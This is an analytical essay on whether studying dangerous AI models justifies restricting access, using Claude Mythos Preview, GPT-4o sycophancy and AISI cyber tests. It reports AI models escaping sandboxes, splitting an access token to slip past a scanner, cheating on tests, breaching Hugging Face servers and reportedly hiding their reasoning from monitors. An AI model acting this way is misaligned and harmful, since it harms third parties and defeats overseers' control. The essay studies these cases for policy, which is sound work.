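# "Too dangerous to release": does the need to study dangerous AI systems justify controlled access?

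## The argument and the ways a model can be released

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the general public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the announcement, gives the main reason as the model's ability to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited group of organisations, which could use the model only for cybersecurity work.

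*Withholding* a finished model means keeping it from the general public, whether or not anyone else can use it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, withheld a text generator named GPT-2 in 2019. In the years that followed, the industry preferred to add protections to a model and then release it, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. By late April 2026, restriction looked like a pattern again. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names GPT-Rosalind alongside Claude Mythos and raises the question of who should govern access to such systems.

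The case for withholding combines two claims that developers make about frontier models, the models at or near the highest capability reached so far. One is that people must build and use dangerous systems before they can understand them. The other is that some systems are too dangerous to make available to everyone. Together, these claims seem to imply that the developer should decide who else gets access, because it already has the model and is studying it. But that conclusion needs much more support than the two claims provide. How much more depends partly on what else the developer could do with a finished model, and it has many options besides "open" and "closed".

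### The gradient of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the options for releasing a model into six levels, using models that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The levels range from fully closed, where nobody outside the developer has access to the model or perhaps even knows it exists, to fully open, where anyone can download everything, including the training data.

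| Form of release | Who can use the model | Who can inspect it | Who can modify it | Can the developer recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (internal use only) | The developer's staff, or some of them | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | Yes |
| Staged release | More people, or the same people with a stronger version, at each planned step | Depends on the channel at each step | Depends on the channel at each step | Only while every copy stays on the developer's servers |
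| Hosted access (a website or app) | The public or selected users | Users see only what goes in and what comes out | Only the developer | Yes |
| API access (other programs can call the model) | The public or selected users, often programmers | Users can test it systematically but do not see the weights | Users, where the developer offers this | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Downloadable (open weights) | Anyone with a copy and strong enough hardware | Anyone with a copy, though the training data may stay private | Anyone with a copy | No |
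| Fully open | Anyone with strong enough hardware | Anyone, down to the training data and code | Anyone, including by training it again | No |

The sharpest division among release methods is between API access and open weights. A model's weights are the numerical parameters set by training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a user, retire the model or update its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from it). The developer loses these controls over any copy that someone downloads.

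Solaiman separates the choice of channel from the choice between public and *gated* access, in which the developer selects the users. Gating works tolerably with a hosted model, since the developer can revoke an account, but is less secure with a downloadable one, because a researcher who has the file can pass it to a colleague. Mythos Preview was a gated model behind an API. Anthropic's page for *Project Glasswing*, the programme for the model's first users, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 further organisations. Participants reach the model through Anthropic's own interface or one of three cloud services, and once their free credits run out they pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Admission is therefore only part of access, and *Beyond Release* (2025) makes the general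 point that what people can do with an available model also depends on their resources, how usable the model is and whether it serves their purpose.

Staged release fits the table awkwardly because it describes when a model is released rather than how people get access to it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, but users could download each size, so OpenAI could delay later releases but could not withdraw earlier ones. A developer that runs every stage on its own servers can return to an earlier stage.

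A model can also occupy more than one row. In November 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations that pass a verification programme. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the two are the same model, but the Mythos version has fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and life sciences. Anthropic had first split a model this way in June, less than three months after the April decision, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). "Too dangerous to release" is therefore a judgement about a model together with the safeguards available for it at a given date.

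Finally, a model can be in use inside a company before it is released. Anthropic's staff had been working with an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company was worried about damage to its own infrastructure, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provides the theory behind the middle rows of the table. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and study and a tool that they can use. Earlier debate about responsible publication had concentrated on the file, and on which code, weights and papers to share. Shevlane thinks this approach offers no good middle option, because users who get too little cannot run the model at all, and users who get enough can run it for any purpose. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot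 whose output was often offensive. Its Microsoft developers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not get the chatbot to reply unless they found a version of the missing code online, and then they had the complete system.

Structured access lets people use a model without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. This requires two sets of controls. *Use controls* govern who may use the system and for what, either through the model's design or through procedures around it, such as vetting. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from removing the use controls or making a copy without them. Vetting achieves little if one approved user can reproduce the model for everybody else. A user can attempt this without stealing the weights, through *distillation*, which means training another model on the first model's outputs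 to copy its abilities. Distillation needs only enough answers, so Shevlane suggests quotas on queries.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. OpenAI approved the users, sorted their projects into allowed, forbidden and case-by-case categories, and could block anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as an example, because OpenAI had no control over what people did with the versions it shared.

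A developer can keep a model's weights private and still let outsiders do more than ask it questions. It can let them fine-tune the model (train it further for a task) under supervision, or it can run a researcher's analysis tool on the weights and send back the results. How much outsiders can inspect is therefore largely the developer's choice rather than a technical limit.

Under *controlled access*, a provider admits users to a model on its own servers and sets limits on their use that it can change or revoke. The disputes of 2026 are mostly about this form of release. Shevlane's concept is slightly wider because it also includes locked-down software on a user's own machine.

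### What the developers claim

Both companies have long held that dangerous systems need to be built and used, but they mean slightly different things by it. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse a model, so OpenAI would release new systems gradually to a widening group. This policy of releasing successive models so that the developer and society learn from real use is called *iterative deployment*.

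OpenAI's later post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, gives the reasoning. If powerful AI arrived in one jump, the only way to prepare would be to treat current systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to warrant, and OpenAI says this is why it handled GPT-2 as it did. It now expects AI to advance in a series of steps, so that each model provides practice for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in this post. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the post favoured releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

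Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a different argument. It says that the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers have to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models can produce convincing evidence of it. These are reasons to build and study large models, but they don't require releasing them to customers. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and at first put safety research ahead of public deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that fits this narrower argument, in which limited internal use of a model exposed failures that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed.

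The Mythos Preview system card is the clearest statement of the claim that some models are too dangerous for general release. The skills that help a defender find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, and Anthropic feared that broad availability would speed up attacks. According to a footnote, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to restrict the model. Anthropic presented the restriction as temporary. There would be no public release until safeguards existed for the most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, but the stated goal was to offer models of this class at scale one day. OpenAI had also written, in its post on safety and alignment, that it might limit a risky model to trusted users, or release things the AI had made but not the AI itself.

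These claims conflict. The more dangerous a model is, the more important it is to know how people will use it, but the fewer people can safely try it. The problem is greatest for OpenAI's version, because a developer that withholds a model loses the public use it was supposed to learn from. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged this tension between empirical understanding and managing risk, but did not say how to balance them. Anthropic's version avoids much of the conflict because staff can study a model that nobody else may use, but the developer may then be the only party to have seen the evidence. In April Anthropic also planned to work around the conflict by trying new safeguards first on a weaker model from its Opus line, which would provide real use to learn from, though of a different model.

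### Seven premises

Neither claim has anything in it about who should hold the keys. To get from the two of them to controlled access by the developer's decision, the argument needs at least these premises:

1. The study of a dangerous model needs real use. Tests before deployment miss things that appear only when people put the model to work.
2. This model can do severe harm. The premise is about a particular model, and what counts is its *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with *substitutes*: a rival model, an open model, stolen weights or any other route to a comparable capability.
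3. Restriction delays attackers more than defenders. Attackers differ here. A *sophisticated adversary*, such as a state agency, has the skill and money to find substitutes, while *opportunistic misuse* comes from people who act only because a tool is easy to get.
4. Defenders use the time gained for protection. They find the flaws, write the repairs and get them installed before others catch up.
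5. The access limits hold. Admitted users do not pass their access on, nobody steals the weights, and the safeguards withstand people who try to get around them.
6. The developer is a trustworthy judge, both of how dangerous the model is and of who should have it, even though it also sells access.
7. No less restrictive alternative does as well, whether that is a staged release, open weights or access for independent researchers.

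The need for real use is a reason to build and run the model, and the severity of the harm is a reason not to publish it. Neither justifies a restriction that doesn't work. Premises 3 to 5 are meant to show that it does, and all three must hold, because a delay protects nobody if defenders waste it, and there is no delay if the model leaks. Defenders also have limited time. The period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does is called a *defender-first window*. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, told Axios on the day of the announcement that other companies would have similar models in six to 18 months.

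### A weak and a strong conclusion

People who say that a model's danger "justifies controlled access" may be drawing either of two conclusions. The weak conclusion is that some restriction is justified for some time. The strong conclusion is that the developer alone may decide who gets access, for as long as it likes.

The weak conclusion does not depend on much of premise 6. Somebody has to judge the danger competently, but it need not be the developer, and in June 2026 it was not. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with a US government directive against their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to one of them, Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI meanwhile released GPT-5.6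 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, but objected to making such a process the long-term default. Someone who thinks these restrictions were right has accepted the weak conclusion and can still reject the strong one.

The strong conclusion requires the developer's judgement to be good enough to go unchecked. It also requires premise 7 to hold against more alternatives, which now include the same restrictions with someone else in charge. Shevlane denies that structured access must concentrate power in technology companies. Governments could set the terms, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, or an independent body could host models from many developers and decide who gets access to each. He also doubts that publishing the weights would distribute power in the relevant sense, because each user gains the freedom to use the model but no say over how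 anyone else uses it. Toh and Jain compare three ways to decide who may use what. Developers who classify their own models are fast, but nobody verifies their work. Statutory thresholds have authority but are slow and coarse. They prefer the third option, an independent evaluation body.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defends the strong conclusion in the documents above, but the April decision came close to it in practice, since Anthropic chose the users and set the terms at its own discretion. The other half of the strong conclusion, "for as long as it likes", became an issue later in the year. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November on a debate inside both companies about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal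 doesn't make it safe". Giving defenders a head start could not justify such a policy, because outside defenders would not have the model either. The policy would need a separate argument that the developer should be the permanent sole user.

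## What internal, limited and public use each reveal

The first premise is that studying a dangerous model requires real use. "Real use" covers both a few engineers trying out a model for an afternoon and the 500 million people a week who, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, were using ChatGPT in spring 2025. Withholding a model rules out only public use, so the question is what public use would reveal that use by staff and testers cannot.

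### Four settings

Developers test a model in the laboratory before anyone puts it to work. They choose the tasks, can repeat them thousands of times, and can switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do. Tests are therefore a good way to answer questions that somebody has thought to ask. Anthropic's researchers, for example, asked an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and send one of them a message, and it did. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on public websites, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

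Staff give the model real work instead of tasks written as tests, so they have every reason to notice when it goes wrong. Anthropic recorded "a few dozen significant incidents" during staff use of Mythos Preview, in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Several times it gained access to resources the company had deliberately withheld. Anthropic adds that the most severe incidents all involved earlier versions. But staff are a narrow group, because many write software, they understand the model, and few want to do harm with it.

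Limited use extends testing to partner organisations' computers and to users who did not build the model. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview partners to cybersecurity work and urged them to keep the model out of settings where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. Both precautions are sensible, but they reduce what the partners can reveal. Anthropic could learn a lot from the partners about finding flaws in software, but almost nothing about how the model responds to someone who asks it for medical advice.

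After a public release, the developer no longer chooses the users or the tasks. The users include children, people in distress and criminals. There are also far more users, so rare failures are much more likely to appear.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that a model fails in a fraction *p* of sessions and that the sessions are independent of each other. The probability that *n* sessions in a row all go well is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If some value of *p* would make such a clean run less than 5% likely, a developer that has seen the clean run can rule out that value with 95% confidence. The highest rate that it cannot rule out is the solution of

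(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Now suppose that fifty partners each run 1,000 sessions and nobody sees a failure. Those 50,000 sessions rule out only failures more common than 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 17,000. How reassuring this is depends on how many people will use the model afterwards. The last column of the table assumes one session per week for each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

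| Sessions without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a week at that rate among 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 330 | 1.5 million |
| 50,000 | about 1 in 17,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 330,000 | 1,500 |
| 500 million | about 1 in 170 million | 3 |

Giving a rude answer 30,000 times a week is a nuisance, but giving working help with an attack on a hospital's computers even a handful of times would be too many. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the partners' 50,000 sessions. The public would run into it about 500 times in the first week.

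The calculation also shows that partner programmes have no great advantage in volume. A company with 2,000 staff who each start ten sessions a day would reach 50,000 sessions in two and a half days. Partners add variety, which the formula does not include.

### Where the formula breaks down

The rule of three holds only if the sessions are independent, have a fixed failure rate, and resemble those after release, and if someone notices every failure. Real use violates all of these conditions, nearly always in ways that make the system look safer than it is.

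A lack of independence is the easiest to correct for. A security team may run the same tool on the same code for weeks, so later sessions add little new information. The usual correction divides the number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sessions per partner and ρ is the correlation between outcomes at the same partner. With 1,000 sessions per partner and a correlation of only 0.01, the divisor is about 11. The 50,000 sessions are then equivalent to about 4,550 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 17,000 to roughly 1 in 1,500. If every session at a partner had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 50, and the partners could not rule out a failure rate of 6%.

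No such correction exists for unrepresentative users. Fifty thousand bug-hunting sessions without a failure put no limit on how often a model fails in conversation with a lonely teenager, because the sample contains no such conversations. A developer can argue that the two kinds of session are alike in some relevant way, but it is then relying on that argument rather than on the number of sessions.

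Attackers are a different problem because they can raise the failure rate. They search for wording that gets past the safeguards, reuse it once they find it, and may publish it. A safeguard that fails on one in a million requests from ordinary users can therefore fail on every request from someone who knows that wording. For attackers, the useful measure is how much effort the search takes. A developer can estimate it by hiring skilled people to attack the model, though they may not think of everything that a large and motivated public would try.

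Finally, users and monitors can report only the failures they recognise, and users who enjoy a failure may report it as a success. If users and monitors notice only one failure in ten, the partners' bound rises tenfold, to about 1 in 1,700.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into that last problem in April 2025. On Thursday 24 April it began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

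OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally gave good results. Safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. A small number of real users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable automated and A/B test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

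The likely cause was a combination of changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Public use did reveal what tests had missed here, but the case supports premise 1 less than it first seems to. The A/B test was also real use by members of the public, and its result was misleading because it measured approval, which flattery wins. Adding users to the same trial would only have made the wrong result more precise. After the launch, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and this was enough to reveal the problem.

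A test for sycophancy might well have caught the problem in the April update before launch. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, discourages it, but the checks before release did not include a test for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. OpenAI has since said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

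OpenAI did need public use to discover how many people had come to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. No laboratory test of the model could have uncovered this, because it is a fact about the users. It also made the failure more serious, because flattery that is irritating from a coding assistant may be dangerous to someone with a mental health problem.

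Learning this also did fairly little harm. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and could replace it within a day. It could not undo what people had done on the model's advice in the meantime, but most conversations with an over-friendly chatbot do no lasting damage. A developer that released a skilled hacking model to find out how people would abuse it might be equally able to switch it off, but the damage done before then might be far greater.

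### A failure that staff found first

In July 2026 OpenAI described a problem it had found in a model before any customer had access to it. The model was built to work on a single task for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. But the same persistence meant that it often kept looking for a way around the limits of its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

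OpenAI gives two main examples. In one, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the public submission. In the other, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so that the scanner would not detect it. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

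OpenAI paused internal use. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can stop it, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to an unacceptable outcome. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before its account.

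Staff use was enough here to reveal that the model would get around restrictions. The failures were common enough to appear among a small number of users, and they did not depend on who the users were. Anyone who set the model a long, frustrating task might have encountered them.

OpenAI does not say how many sessions its staff ran or how many incidents they saw, so outsiders cannot work out a failure rate or check the improvement. OpenAI is also generous in what it counts as low severity. One missed case was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The contest submission also reached people outside the company. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The leak was harmless, even useful, but it came from a model that outsiders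 were not supposed to be able to use.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, its investigators connected suspicious activity on its network with a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It believed an autonomous AI agent was responsible but did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack.

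The company had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, using weaker safeguards than its customers get in order to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Many copies of these models were working as *agents*, programs that carry out a task step by step without a person directing each step. They were stuck on test problems, some of which may have had no solution, and began to look for ways to cheat. In the process, they got out of their isolated environments and reached Hugging Face.

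The attack took place mostly over one weekend. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes these figures from OpenAI's technical report and adds that the agents reached systems at other companies and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of the agents took part in the activity against Hugging Face, according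 to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Withholding the main model from the public did not protect Hugging Face, because access controls address misuse by people, and nobody had asked these agents to attack anyone. The case also raises a problem for premise 1, because studying a dangerous ability caused the damage. Testers lowered the safeguards to learn what the models could do, and the models used those abilities against a third party.

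OpenAI also had evidence of the problem about six weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the company opened a security incident, closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message channel or understand its importance. Internal use therefore revealed the danger, but the knowledge did not reach someone who would act on it.

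OpenAI had meant most of these runs to be separate, and anyone applying the rule of three would have treated them as independent. But once the agents could exchange messages, one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. A thousand uneventful runs by isolated agents would have been poor evidence of how a thousand agents in contact would behave.

One possible response to all this is to build better sandboxes rather than stop studying dangerous models in-house. OpenAI has taken this approach, with stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' reasoning, and it may work. But OpenAI was not uniquely careless, since Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks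 of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Developers therefore have to demonstrate that they can study their models safely in-house, and this becomes harder with each stronger model.

### The November debate about internal-only models

On 24 November 2026, four months after the intrusion, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

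The two companies replied through spokespeople. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and cited a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow for more security. Neither statement contradicts what the sources said about the models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to the charge about profits.

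Much of this comes from anonymous sources. Two dozen sources can show that a debate exists, but not that "many" employees take one side of it, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The report gives no test results that an outsider could check. But parts of it match what the companies have said publicly. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, which fits the sources' complaint about models that cheat to score higher. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

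The most troubling claim is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. This claim has less support, and for now it depends on anonymous testimony. In OpenAI's two published accounts from the summer, the models instead disclosed what they were doing. The long-horizon model wrote plainly that it was evading a scanner, and one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Newer models may well behave differently.

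If a model behaves well only because someone is watching, the case for learning from tests and monitored staff use is weaker, because both are informative only when a model behaves under observation as it would elsewhere. However many sessions the model completed without failure, they would put no upper limit on its failure rate when unobserved. Public use would be a poor remedy because it would expose the hidden behaviour mainly through the harm that behaviour caused.

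Some of the people Mills spoke to think one solution is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell products for business, science and mathematics that draw on them. Unreleased models are already producing such results. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But researchers also warned that internal testing and use carry their own risks, according to Business Today's summary of the report. A company that did this would lose most of what it could learn about the model from public use, and would still face the kind of risk that reached Hugging Face.

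### What the premise supports

Without public use, it is hard to learn what people choose to do with a system, how it affects them over months, and which accidents happen too rarely for a small group to encounter. Determined attackers may also find methods that hired testers overlook. Yet a developer can learn much of this without giving the public its most dangerous model. People confide in a chatbot whether or not it can write an exploit, so a developer can study the habit just as well with a weaker model or a version without the dangerous abilities. Anthropic's plan in April to try new safeguards first on an Opus model relied on a similar substitution. The substitute is imperfect, because a stronger model may attract different uses and fail in different ways, but it makes public use of the most dangerous model much less necessary.

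Laboratory tests and staff use are better suited to finding out how capable a model is at its most dangerous tasks and whether it stays within limits when a task is long and frustrating. These are also the properties that most often lead a developer to withhold a model. Premise 1 is therefore true in a form that is compatible with withholding. Supervised use by a limited group catches many of the important things that tests alone miss. But when a model is withheld, the developer may hold all the evidence unless it gives outside evaluators access.

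Premise 1, that people need to use a dangerous model to understand it, applies only if such a model exists. Whether anyone should build one is a separate question. A developer cannot justify building the model by the need to study it, since without the model there would be nothing to study. The usual further reason is that someone else will build a similar system anyway. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, early study could give everyone else time to prepare. But each company that acts on this forecast about its competitors helps to make it come true.

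Even if the forecast is right, companies have to learn the lessons in time to use them. OpenAI's staff saw agents evading their restrictions in May, and the company was still running the tests in July. The insiders who want training to stop can fully accept premise 1. They may think the companies have learned enough from building these models to know that they should not build stronger ones yet.

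## How a lab shows that a model is dangerous

Premise 2 is that the model can do severe harm, beyond what people could already do without it. When Anthropic made this claim about Claude Mythos Preview, most outsiders could not test the claim because they could not use the model. They had to rely on what Anthropic published, on the few organisations with access, and on the programmers who received the model's bug reports.

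### From a test score to harm

Someone who calls a hacking model dangerous might mean that it does well in tests, that it can break into systems people are defending, or that its release would cause damage, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

To show that a model does well in tests, a developer needs tasks with a clear pass or fail, enough repetitions to rule out luck, and older models' scores on the same tasks. It also has to make sure the model is not remembering answers from its training data. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of that model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that zero-day vulnerabilities are useful for this because nobody has published them.

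To break into a defended system, an attacker needs both a flaw and an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to make a computer do something it should not. Systems have layers of defence, so the attacker often needs several exploits in a chain. A browser, for example, runs web pages inside a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over a page still cannot reach the user's files. Large companies also employ people who watch for intruders. A test is good evidence about defended systems only if the testers leave such defences in place.

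Harm depends on people as well as on the model. Let *N* be the number of attacks that people attempt, *p* the fraction that succeed and *L* the average damage from a success. If 1 marks the world in which the developer releases the model and 0 the world in which it does not, the release adds harm equal to

*N*₁*p*₁*L*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀*L*₀.

Suppose attackers with existing tools would make 100 attempts and succeed in 10% of them. If a new model leads to 200 attempts and 15% succeed, there are 30 successful attacks instead of 10. A laboratory test estimates only the success rate with the new model (*p*₁), under the conditions of that test. The other numbers depend on who gets the model, what else they could use and how well their victims maintain their computers. According to Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, much real-world harm comes from flaws that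 a software maker has already announced and fixed but that remain on machines nobody has updated.

### The evidence for Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran two of the best-known tests itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built and ran a simulated attack on a company network, and published the April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview in May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The table compares the results with those of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous flagship.

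| Test | Who ran it | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Missing defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce known flaws | Anthropic, using a public benchmark | 83.1% | 66.6% | The test involves no defended system |
| Firefox 147: turn crashes into exploits | Anthropic | 181 working exploits in 250 trials | 2 in several hundred attempts | The browser's process sandbox and other layers |
| The Last Ones: take over a network in 32 steps | AISI | 3 of 10 attempts in April, 6 of 10 for the newer version | None | Active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms |

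Each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks gives the model a general description of a flaw to reproduce. According to scores reported by The Decoder, Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6, a clear gain in skill. But the descriptions indicate what to look for, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that with known flaws it can be hard to distinguish skill from memory.

Mythos Preview's success rate in Anthropic's Firefox test depended heavily on two flaws. Opus 4.6 had already found a set of crashes in the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages. Anthropic sorted these into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five tries at each. To succeed, the model had to turn a crash into an exploit that read a secret and copied it elsewhere. It did so in 181 of the 250 trials and gained partial control in 29 more. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, Firefox's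 developer, had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, the full success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Section 3* of an online guide to the system card. That would be about 11 trials in 250, though the model still gained partial control in most of the others.

Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably. The new model was therefore much better at turning a promising flaw into an exploit, but it could use fewer flaws than "181 against 2" suggests. The test also ran without the sandbox, so the result does not show that the model could take over an ordinary Firefox user's computer.

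AISI's simulation, *The Last Ones*, covers a network attack from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

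Ten attempts are too few to measure progress between versions. If both versions were equally good, a gap as large as three successes versus six would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and no model had done so before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI was already building harder tests with active defences. AISI may have underestimated the model, because its results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

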